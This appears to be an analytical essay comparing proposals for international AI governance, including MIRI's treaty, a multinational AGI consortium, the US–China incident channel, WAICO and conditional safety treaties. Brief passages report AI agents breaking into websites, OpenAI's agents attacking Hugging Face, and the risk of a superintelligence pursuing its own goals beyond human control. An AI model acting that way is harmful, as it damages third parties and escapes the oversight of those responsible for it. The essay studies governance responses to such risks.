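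Bayer (2025) considers the IAEA comparison only partly valid because AI development is decentralised and moves fast. Decentralisation is the weaker objection for frontier AI, since a few companies do most of the work, but speed is a much stronger one. The amount of plutonium in a bomb changes slowly, if at all, whereas Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval, would match what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today in a little over four years. To catch the same systems, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to a single chip in about two and a half years. Progress can also be sudden, and by the same estimate the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gave about two years' worth of improvement at once.

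MIRI replies that the Director-General could tighten the limits at once in an urgent case, subject to the Council's approval after thirty days. It adds that the treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, so the limits would not need to fall so fast. Scher and colleagues think restricting this research is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The website draft would let the agency interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors inside some organisations.

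These powers go far beyond what the IAEA or the OPCW does in ordinary inspections. Their treaties limit what states may do with materials and weapons, and neither lets an agency decide which scientific papers people may write. The drafters cite American secrecy laws on nuclear research as a precedent, but one country passed those laws to protect its own secrets. Without the research ban, though, the computing limits would lose much of their value within a few years, so a state that rejects the ban has good reason to doubt the rest of the plan.

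### What members would gain

States accepted nuclear and chemical weapons controls partly because they received something in return. The IAEA offered help with civil nuclear power, and the Chemical Weapons Convention offered protection against chemical attack and easier trade in some chemicals. Many of the states that gave up chemical weapons had also come to see little military use for them.

MIRI's treaty would give ordinary members safe AI services, technical help and access to chips, and exporters would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside it. This could attract states with no AI industry of their own. The bargain is worst for the United States, one of the two members the treaty needs most. The United States already has the chips, and Scher and colleagues concede that it would lose its technological lead and that industry and financial markets would also bear costs.

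Defenders reply that the strongest states would gain the most important benefit, survival. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, argues that no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control and that would strip every state of its sovereignty. Persuasion similarly argues that a superintelligent system, unlike a nuclear weapon, could pursue its own objectives instead of its owner's. If that is right, winning the race is worth nothing, and governments have a better reason to accept inspectors than they had in 1946.

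The argument depends on governments believing that they could not control such a system. A government that expects to control it will see the ban as a demand to give up a decisive advantage, much as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan. Experts disagree about the danger. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. That is a large share for a risk of that size, but most respondents gave a lower figure or none. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to act on, but they admit that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree.

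In *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration*, Coral calls nuclear weapons a counter-productive analogy for AI and prefers the Human Genome Project, which used a powerful technology for public benefit. A similar shared project might attract states that would never accept a ban, but it would not give anyone the right to inspect a developer that stayed outside it.

MIRI's own plan would also need an agency that does better than the IAEA. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still built bombs. The world has lived with those four failures, but the website draft compares a single superintelligence outside the treaty to a full nuclear war. A body with a more modest aim, such as making developers test their models and report accidents, could miss some cases and still be worth having.

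That is a reason to start with narrower powers, and defenders can cite some precedents. IPS Journal points out that governments set up the International Energy Agency quickly after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, in 1989. Neither had to inspect a rival's most valuable technology, so they are better evidence that states can found a body quickly than that they would give it strong powers. Scher and colleagues also propose stages, beginning with transparency and measures to build confidence. The IAEA grew in a similar way. It had existed for more than a decade when the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it much wider duties, so the treaty's negotiators did not have to create an inspectorate from nothing. An AI agency might not have a decade to wait, but trained staff and working relations with developers would save time if governments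 later decided to give it more powers.

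## The case for starting with a few AI powers

American and Chinese companies train the most capable AI models, and their chips come from a supply chain that runs largely through Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. If these governments agreed on rules, their rules would cover most development, whatever other countries did. Supporters of a small start therefore want the AI powers to negotiate first and admit other states later. The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues starts with about the smallest group possible, putting only the United States and China on its council at first.

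A smaller group has fewer vetoes. If a text needs everyone's consent and each government independently has a 90% chance of accepting it, three governments would all accept it about 73% of the time, and twenty only about 12%. These figures are only an illustration, because real governments bargain and influence one another. The main difficulty, which the figures leave out, is that some vetoes are much harder to overcome than others. The United States and China might be almost as hard to satisfy in a group of two as in a group of 193.

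Secrets are also easier to keep in a small group. An AI body might handle details of unpatched security flaws, or a model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with enough chips run a copy. Each new member adds officials who could leak this information. But trust probably matters more than size, since three friendly governments can share things that the United States and China would hide from each other.

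Taiwan's status also complicates choosing members by their place in the supply chain. The island makes most of the world's most advanced chips, but China claims it and opposes its membership of organisations of states. A treaty that included China would have to cover Taiwan's factories some other way, perhaps through the export rules of the United States and its partners.

### The Multinational AGI Consortium

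Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed that a group of states develop advanced AI together. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The states that signed up would jointly support the consortium, share its benefits equitably among themselves and enforce a worldwide moratorium on all other advanced AI development. Companies could still build narrow models, which do one kind of task.

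Miotti gave more detail later that month in *Taking control* (2023), written with Akash Wasil. The consortium would hire researchers from around the world to work on controlling very powerful systems. The researchers would need security clearances and work in closed facilities on an isolated network. A global cap on computing power would limit everyone else, so the researchers would not have to race a competitor. More ambitious development would wait until world leaders and AI experts had decided it was safe.

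Any large training run outside the consortium would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to judge whether a company's run was safe. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have simplified inspection of nuclear plants in the same way.

Hausenloy and colleagues set aside the question of whether states would accept the moratorium. A few AI powers could probably found the consortium, since they host most of the development the moratorium would stop. But they would have to give up their companies' most valuable work, and the United States and China would have to do some of their most sensitive research in the same institution. A consortium with a monopoly would also have no competitor to expose its mistakes, and a single theft could hand over the world's most advanced system.

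Sharing the benefits is meant to make membership attractive. But "equitably" could mean equal shares or shares in proportion to what each member pays, and a poor country would get much less under the second. *Taking control* also promises the world democratic oversight of advanced AI, which is hard to reconcile with limiting the benefits to signatories unless nearly every state can join.

### The combat aircraft convention

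Governments have already set up a small organisation to manage secret technology. Japan, the United Kingdom and Italy are developing a fighter aircraft together and want it ready by 2035. Their *Convention on the Establishment of the Global Combat Air Programme* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2024) creates an international organisation to run the project and expressly gives it legal personality.

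Each government appoints the same number of representatives to the organisation's Steering Committee, which has a rotating chair and serves as both a plenary and a council. Below it, an executive agency manages the programme, prepares the budget and signs contracts with manufacturers. The committee elects the agency's chief executive, and the convention requires nationals of different member states to fill the top posts.

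The headquarters is in the United Kingdom, and the agency can open branches in the other two countries. The convention itself contains most of the immunities that the OPCW had to negotiate separately with the Netherlands, so the agency and its host mainly have to specify which buildings the agency will use. A small AI body could save time in the same way, because its host would probably be one of the founders.

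To protect secrets, the committee must set up a group of security experts from each country and maintain a common policy on classified information. The duty to protect that information continues after a member leaves. The convention also makes an exception to staff immunity. A British member of staff who breaks British secrecy law has no immunity from prosecution in Britain, even for official acts. This exception is sensible for an aircraft project but could be dangerous for an AI inspectorate, because an American inspector who reported a violation by an American developer might face prosecution at home for revealing secrets.

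The staff are also less independent than inspectors should be. The three member governments must not try to influence them, but most of the staff are those governments' own officials, and only such officials may hold key positions. This matters less when they are building an aircraft their governments want than it would for inspectors, who would have to report facts their governments might want to hide.

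Each founder can keep a fourth country out for as long as it likes. The committee must agree unanimously before the agency can negotiate with a possible new member, and the member states must agree unanimously to admit it.

The organisation was quick to set up. The three prime ministers announced the programme in December 2022, and ministers signed the convention on 14 December 2023, according to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *GCAP Trilateral Defence Ministerial Joint Statement* (2023). The ministry's *GCAP Joint Statement* (2024) records that all three parliaments had approved it by 19 November 2024. By 9 December, the British government's page for the *Convention on the Establishment of the Global Combat Air Programme* (2023) noted its ratification. The convention took effect that month, about a year after signature, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years.

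Part of that speed came from leaving questions open. The convention leaves the committee's decision procedures, the form of members' contributions and the detailed rules on classified information to further arrangements between the governments. Its text leaves unclear whether one government can block an ordinary decision. Members settle disputes by consultation, with no court or arbitrator if that fails. Friendly governments with a common project can accept these gaps, but rivals who expect to accuse each other of cheating would want firmer rules before signing.

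### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have started with much less than an organisation. In September 2026, after President Xi Jinping visited Washington, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel for communicating about incidents. The White House said the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI, would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's foreign ministry described the same two arrangements (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*). But the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what each side would disclose (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026).

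On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

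Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Chinese state-media report, says that Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The next day, Trump announced that the two countries would set "joint guardrails", but he gave no details of their content, date or method, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent was more specific about military AI, saying that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

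A channel like this could be useful without a treaty, a secretariat or a council. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely reason for an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A quick message could keep the victim's government from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack.

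The channel would still need some rules and staff. Triolo says that each government must first make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments must then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He would also give the work to dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutes. Under a comparable arrangement agreed in 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union each opened a separately staffed Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in its own capital to notify the other of missile launches.

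The main limitation is that each side learns only what the other chooses to send. No neutral party could check whether a report was complete, or whether a government had kept quiet about an incident. The two countries could use the dialogue to agree on definitions and test methods, which a later treaty would need anyway. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China objected.

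### The states left out

Neither an incident channel between two countries nor a shared fighter aircraft imposes obligations on other countries. But a small group that tried to limit AI development everywhere would be making rules for governments that had no part in writing them. The objection that a small group lacks legitimacy is therefore much stronger against the consortium than against the US–China dialogue.

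Excluded states could refuse the rules, and one might invite developers to move there. It would need chips, which the founders could try to withhold. The United States already has some tools for this. Its November rules cover chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent, and Trump has announced penalties for companies that build data centres abroad. But these measures serve American economic and strategic interests, and the penalties would hurt countries that had broken no safety rule. A government that could neither host data centres nor vote on the rules would have good reason to see safety as a pretext.

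The founders might also entrench their lead. If they banned new training above a certain size, American and Chinese companies could keep selling the models they had already trained, and nobody else could build a rival. India has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and has long made a similar complaint about it, because it lets only the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons.

Supporters of a small start can reply that waiting for every state to join would leave developers without binding international limits in the meantime. They can add that excluded states would also benefit if the founders restrained their own companies. Both replies are persuasive for rules that bind only the founders, but weaker as a defence of a permanent monopoly on advanced AI.

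It would be better to settle the terms of entry at the start. The founding treaty could promise membership to any state that applied the same controls at home and admitted inspectors. It could let a majority decide on applications, so that no single founder could block one, and set a date on which the founders' special seats expired. The combat aircraft convention contains none of these terms. Three countries can share the cost of an aircraft without them, but an AI body intended to become universal would need them.

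The Antarctic Treaty shows that a small founding group can admit others, though slowly. Twelve states signed it in 1959, and other states can gain a vote by doing substantial research in Antarctica. In the 1980s Malaysia attacked the arrangement at the United Nations as an exclusive club. Brazil, India and China gained votes during that decade, and the number of voting states is now more than double the original twelve. An AI treaty should not copy the entry test, because requiring states to show advanced AI work to earn a vote would reward them for starting the kind of projects the treaty was meant to control.

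Shared benefits, like those MIRI's treaty offers its ordinary members, could give excluded states a reason to accept the rules before they had much say in them. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty's nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith, and other members have complained for decades about how little those powers have done. Excluded states would therefore have reason to ask for fixed amounts of benefits on fixed dates, and for the right to suspend their own obligations if the founders did not deliver.

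## The World AI Cooperation Organization and the case for cooperation without inspection

An agreement between the United States and China would leave out many countries that have no frontier developers to inspect. Their more pressing problem is getting access to AI. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a treaty body that China proposed in 2025 and will host in Shanghai, offers them training, technology and an equal vote. Its reported functions do not include inspection.

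### From proposal to ratification

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. No country formally announced it would join until the following summer, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai.

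Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed the next day, according to the Beijing news site Qianlong. That made 37 signatories. By 12 August, China's foreign minister was referring to 38 founding states, so one more seems to have signed early that month.

China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November. Three days later, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, a foreign ministry spokesman said China was the first country to ratify and would keep working to get the organisation running. The Council had presumably not met by then. On 18 November, the Russian state news service Vesti reported that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had signed a decree accepting the agreement and instructing Russia's foreign ministry to notify China, which as depositary keeps the original text and collects other states' acceptances.

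It is not clear whether the agreement is in force. Klerk, a Russian business news site, gives 26 November as the effective date of both the agreement and the Russian decree. The date more likely applies to the decree, because some Russian government decrees take effect seven days after publication. A treaty like this one normally enters into force when a set number of states have accepted it, so acceptances from China and Russia alone would be enough only if that number were very low. A notice from China as depositary would settle the matter. Until a state ratifies the agreement, calling it a "founding member" means little more than that it has signed.

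### What the agreement provides

The Russian foreign ministry has published the text. Anna Sytnik, a member of a Russian expert council on the BRICS group of emerging economies, analysed it in the newspaper *Kommersant*. WAICO is open to every state and covers only civilian uses of AI. Its aims include safety, international cooperation and a smaller technological gap between countries.

The World AI Cooperation Organization has two permanent organs, a Council and a Secretariat. Every member sits on the Council and has one vote. The Council tries to decide by consensus and, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority. It can also admit observers and create subsidiary bodies and working groups, according to SESEC.

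| | WAICO | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Civilian AI | Chemical weapons and the chemicals used to make them |
| Main organs | Council of all members, Secretariat | Conference of all members, 41-member Executive Council, Secretariat |
| Inspectors | None reported | Part of the Secretariat |
| If consensus fails | Two-thirds majority | Two-thirds majority in the Conference on matters of substance |
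| Standing expert body | None | Scientific Advisory Board |
| Disputes | Consultations | Negotiation, or the International Court of Justice if both sides agree |
| Regular income | Annual contributions | Assessed contributions |

Sytnik notes that WAICO has no compulsory arbitration, but this is a weak criticism because the Chemical Weapons Convention has none either. Under the IAEA's stricter statute, unsettled disputes about the statute's meaning go to the International Court of Justice unless the parties agree on another method. But a body that asks little of its members will probably have few legal disputes with them.

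WAICO has the powers of a forum and an aid agency. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source development. SESEC also lists training, joint research and matching countries that need AI with suppliers.

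WAICO's standards work comes closest to oversight. A common security test, for example, would give national regulators a standard to apply to developers. But none of WAICO's functions would let it enter a data centre, demand a model or its records, license a training run, investigate an accident or punish a violation. The doctrine of implied powers would not help much, because an organisation can harmonise standards without inspecting anyone.

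The agreement connects WAICO to the United Nations mostly through its aims, which do not make it a UN specialised agency. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. According to SESEC, one of WAICO's three priorities is to support the UN, partly by carrying out the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which states decided to create the UN's AI panel and dialogue.

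Guterres attended the signing. The next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative on AI governance and said, "Every nation needs a seat at the table", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Hárs, a Hungarian international lawyer, notes in *WAICO emerges* (2026) that Guterres did not explicitly endorse the organisation. His remarks were friendly but gave WAICO no official standing at the UN.

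Neither Sytnik nor SESEC describes a headquarters agreement with China or WAICO's rules on immunities. Staff in Shanghai would need firm protection from Chinese courts and police before they could safely publish a finding that embarrassed the government or a Chinese developer.

### Access before control

Supporters of WAICO start from the unequal distribution of AI. Sytnik writes that most states take part in discussions about AI rules, but a minority controls the models, computing power, data and standards. The UN gives 193 states a place to agree on principles, but it does not provide chips, cloud computing or rights to use models. A country without any of these gains little at first from a rule on how American companies train their models. It might gain much more from engineers who can adapt a model to its language or use one to predict floods.

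Kazakhstan gave similar reasons for joining. Its government wanted to exchange good practice, build its skills and narrow the technological gap, according to the Kazakh news site Zakon.kz. Elgeldina reports in *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization* that the responsible ministry expected no negative social, economic or legal consequences. This is plausible because the agreement imposes so few obligations, which also helps explain how China gathered 38 signatories in less than a month.

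Safety is another argument for putting access first. A government without technical staff cannot test a model before its hospitals use it, or work out what happened after an AI agent breaks into a bank. Training people now could also make stronger oversight easier later, because an international inspectorate would need competent national authorities to work with and would be more widely trusted if its inspectors did not all come from the countries that build the models.

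So far, most of the concrete offers come from China. Sytnik lists 5,000 training places for people from developing countries, AI application centres that China would set up with regional groups, and a weather-warning system called MAZU for 30 countries. A Chinese government plan released on 17 July also covers better data, access to computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). These would be useful, but training courses and weather warnings fall far short of an equal share in frontier AI. American export controls also make it hard for China to buy the most advanced chips, which limits how much computing power it can offer others.

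The IAEA is the best precedent for a body that starts by offering benefits, but from the beginning it required states that took its help to accept inspection of the project. WAICO has no comparable requirement. If its members receive models and training unconditionally, they will have little reason to accept inspectors later in order to keep that help.

WAICO could fix part of this without becoming an inspectorate. As a condition of individual projects, the Council could require a country receiving a powerful model to protect it from theft and report serious accidents. These conditions would still not address the main problem, because they would not apply to the companies that train advanced models.

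The argument for access first also depends on having enough time. If the most dangerous systems are decades away, states can build skills and trust before they negotiate controls. The UN's scientific panel has already warned that existing safeguards are failing, which makes a long delay harder to defend. WAICO also supports open-source AI, and nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights. The benefits of publishing clearly outweigh that risk for a model that translates farming advice, but probably not for one that can carry out serious cyberattacks.

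Supporters have a good reply to part of this objection. Togo should not have to wait for a weather-warning system until the United States and China agree on inspections, because giving Togo that system does not bring superintelligence any closer. Supporters who argue this way defend WAICO as a development body, but they also concede that states would need a different organisation to oversee frontier developers.

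### Votes, expertise and money

On paper, China has no more power in the Council than Lesotho, and it could not pass or block a proposal alone. If all 38 founding states ratified and voted, a proposal would need 26 votes to pass without consensus, and any 13 states could block it. SESEC's list includes 13 African signatories, enough to block a proposal if they voted together.

Sytnik objects that equal votes do not give members an equal part in preparing decisions. In most organisations, the secretariat drafts the budgets, work plans and technical papers that members vote on. The agreement requires regard for regional balance in choosing the Council's chair and the Secretariat's staff, but does not make rotation compulsory. SESEC points out that most members have limited technical capabilities. Their delegates might therefore find it hard to challenge a complicated draft standard, even with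 enough votes to reject it.

Independent experts could help them, but the agreement creates no standing scientific body. The Council may set one up as a subsidiary body, and WAICO could use the reports of the UN's panel. Both would be worth doing, but the UN panel summarises research and does not review draft standards, and a committee that depended on the Council could lose its mandate after an unwelcome finding. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention avoided that risk by requiring a Scientific Advisory Board in the treaty itself.

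The funding rules carry a similar risk. WAICO is funded by members' annual contributions and income from joint projects, and with the Council's approval it may accept donations from states, companies, individuals and others. Sytnik found no limit on the share that one donor may provide, no compulsory public register of donations and no separate procedure for conflicts of interest. A Chinese developer could therefore pay for work on a standard that its own products already met. By contrast, the resolution that set up the UN's panel and dialogue requires donations to be public.

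Supporters could reply that poor members need someone richer to pay for the training. The Council can refuse a donation, but this is difficult for a new organisation with few other sources of money. A limit on each donor's share and a public register would be better protection than the power to refuse, and the Council could probably adopt both in its financial rules without amending the agreement.

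### Chinese standards and Chinese influence

Standards are the most likely route for Chinese influence. Sytnik describes WAICO as continuing Beijing's long policy of proposing rules, starting technical committees, signing mutual-recognition agreements and writing Chinese requirements into contracts and aid programmes abroad. If WAICO's members adopted a standard based on Chinese practice, Chinese companies could sell to them without changing their products, while competitors would have to adapt theirs. SESEC considers it an open question whether the organisation will develop real pluralism or spread Chinese-led standards in practice.

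Hárs sees a familiar strategy in which China works through existing organisations, such as the World Health Organization, when it can gain enough influence there, and builds its own, such as the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, when it cannot. He adds that Ethiopia and Kenya had little choice but to sign because of their debts to China. That is possible, but he offers no evidence of how either government decided, and both had ordinary reasons to want training and technology. He also wrote two days after the signing, before the text was public.

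The comparison with the bank partly favours WAICO. Votes in the bank depend largely on each member's capital holding, and China has enough votes to block the most important decisions. WAICO gives each member one vote, which formally gives China much less control. Xu (2025), a commentator for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, presented the proposal as an answer to deepening divisions over technology. China's foreign ministry promises joint consultation and shared benefits. Members could test those promises early by asking for a non-Chinese head of the Secretariat or by voting down a Chinese draft.

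Hárs also noted that the public statements at WAICO's launch did not discuss human rights. In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature an AI convention that centres on human rights. States can sign both agreements, as Georgia has. But a government that joined only WAICO would apparently take on no comparable duties towards its citizens.

### The missing members

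No G7 or EU country has signed, so WAICO has no authority over the American companies that build many of the most capable models. The United States' refusal fits its general hostility to global AI governance, and Hárs thinks the EU's approach to regulation is probably incompatible with WAICO's.

Membership also has gaps outside the West. Seven of the 11 BRICS members have signed, but India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have not. In their September declaration from Delhi, BRICS leaders welcomed the Shanghai AI conference but did not mention the organisation, which was founded just before it. Bangladesh chose to be an observer, and Singapore was still considering its invitation when Sytnik wrote.

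Supporters reply that any state may join, while Western groups such as the G7 are closed clubs. China's foreign ministry says it would welcome more members. According to a Chinese estimate that SESEC cites, the first 37 signatories cover nearly half of the world's population and territory, although China accounts for a large part of that population. Western countries have changed their minds about a Chinese-led institution before. Britain, France and Germany became founding members of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank over US objections.

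American pressure may make that harder this time. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI infrastructure and technology, on 25 June, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* (2026). Three weeks later, the same minister signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. WAICO's agreement allows members to belong to both, but according to Sytnik, Washington had drafted, though not yet issued, a warning that Pax Silica members who also join a rival Chinese system could lose their place. If the United States enforced it, developing countries would have to choose between two suppliers, and those that joined WAICO for the access it offers could lose access to American technology.

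India's decision on joining will be a useful measure of whether the organisation can become more than a Chinese-led group. India wants to speak for developing countries itself and has long been China's rival, so it has little reason to join a body that Beijing controls. Sytnik thinks that India could join if WAICO gave members real influence over decisions, and that the question may come up in 2027, when China chairs BRICS.

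## The case for national regulators instead of a new agency

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization leaves its members to regulate AI companies under their own laws. People who want regulation to stay national disagree about how much countries should cooperate. Some reject any international control of AI. Others would accept voluntary cooperation, such as joint tests and shared warnings, as long as each country writes its own rules. A third group wants a binding treaty but would have national bodies test the models and enforce its limits.

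### The American position

The US government has rejected international control of AI but shown some interest in voluntary cooperation. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*.

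He gave fuller reasons the following February in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He argued that AI governance must be local because it should serve the needs of particular people. In his view, policies built around speculative risks protect established companies from competition and shut developing countries out of the AI economy, and central control in the name of safety makes tyranny more likely. He complained that the UN's Global Dialogue kept up a "general atmosphere of fear". He then offered other countries help with buying American AI, including finance from US agencies and technical volunteers, so the US government also has a commercial reason to oppose rules that might slow sales.

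Regulation can weaken competition because large companies can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than small ones, but rules that apply only to the largest training runs would hardly affect small companies.

Other American statements are more open to cooperation. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported cooperation among like-minded countries but opposed burdensome rules and Chinese influence on standards, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called the White House "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". He added that it was discussing joint work on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes, but had not decided how to proceed. The administration has also withdrawn from several international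 organisations. It seems to object mainly to institutions that could make rules for American companies, which would explain why it could still agree to an incident channel with China.

National rules can also change behaviour abroad without a treaty. *International AI Institutions* cites export controls on chips and the "Brussels effect", in which EU rules spread to other countries. But this works best for governments with a large market or control over chips, and Barbados has neither.

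### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Under the accord, each company should monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent outside evaluator should then assess the safeguards, and a committee of independent directors should receive the findings.

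The one-page accord has no legal force, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies understood that "they have to self-police", according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*.

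The outside evaluator is the most useful part, because the work would train people a regulator could later hire. But each company can presumably choose its own evaluator, and can ignore the findings without breaking any law. The signatories also agreed to develop common standards, and the accord allows for its measures to become law later. Until they do, other governments must rely mostly on the companies' promises.

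### The knowledge objection

Some critics think that a central body could not regulate AI well even if every government supported it. The newsletter kolaking bases this argument on the work of Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek. Mises argued that planners cannot rationally allocate scarce resources without market prices. Hayek argued that no committee can collect the knowledge an economy depends on, because it is local, often unspoken and always changing. On this view, entrepreneurs who bear the losses from their own mistakes will correct them faster than UN officials can.

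This is a good argument against a body that would decide which AI products to build or who should get computing power. It applies strongly to the Multinational AGI Consortium, which would have a monopoly on advanced development. It is much weaker against an inspectorate, because inspectors can test whether a model can break into a bank's network without knowing what the model is worth to customers. Trial and error also works badly when the harm falls on somebody else, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

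The argument doesn't favour national regulators either. A regulator in Washington has no more access than one in Geneva to the scattered knowledge Hayek described, and kolaking distrusts both, citing Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance.

Wyckoff (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, argues more moderately that governments should expand the existing network of institutions instead of centralising it, because only a distributed network can keep pace with AI. Speed is a difficulty for a treaty, since states may take years to ratify an amendment. But a treaty can let a technical body change its numerical limits without an amendment, as both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's drafts do.

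Most national regulators would also have very little to regulate. An Oxford-led study that kolaking cites found that only 32 countries host specialised AI data centres. Kolaking uses the figure to dismiss African governments' demands for a say in AI rules. Because so few countries host these centres, most governments would have to rely on what American and Chinese regulators chose to tell them.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

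A treaty could oblige national regulators to act without giving their work to an international agency. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would rely on AI safety institutes, the government bodies in several countries that test advanced models. The treaty is "conditional" because developers would have to pause only if the institutes judged a model's risk unacceptable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed treaty, by contrast, would ban large training runs from the start.

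The institutes would first set a computing threshold above which a model needs oversight, and would revise it as technology changed. Scholefield and colleagues do not propose a number, but the international proposals they reviewed set thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts national thresholds higher, at around 10²⁶ FLOP, although the EU's is 10²⁵.

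An institute or another public body would test each model above the threshold at intervals during its development, and could examine the model's internal workings as well as its answers. Accredited private auditors would check how the developer protects against theft and manages risk. The institutes could also demand a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks are below a set level.

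If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, whether from misuse, malfunction or loss of human control, the member states would have to make sure development paused. Cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers used, and governments would track chips. The treaty would ideally cover military models too. Scholefield and colleagues accept that it could not work without the United States and China.

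The trigger is the hardest part to get right. Britain's institute has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, points out that it is also hard to prove danger with these tests. A model that fails a test of biological knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes cannot necessarily help a beginner make a weapon. A government that wanted to protect its leading company could call almost any result inconclusive. Safety cases would help by making the developer prove that its system is safe, but officials would still have to decide whether the proof was good enough.

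The proposal also has no rule for settling disagreements. If the American institute approved a model and a Chinese one objected, the members would need a vote or an arbiter, and they would be close to creating the council of an international agency.

Access to models would be a similar problem. Scholefield and colleagues expect that an institute may get deep access only to models built in its own country, so institutes elsewhere would have to accept its results. The American and British institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, which shows that close allies can share this work. Those tests are weak evidence that the United States would let Chinese officials examine an unreleased American model.

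### Certifying governments

An international body could audit national regulators and leave them to oversee the companies. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whether a state's rules and enforcement met international standards. It would not certify individual companies or models.

Trade would give governments a reason to seek a certificate. Members would ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter account, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could start the system and draw in others through trade. Their proposal excludes military and intelligence systems.

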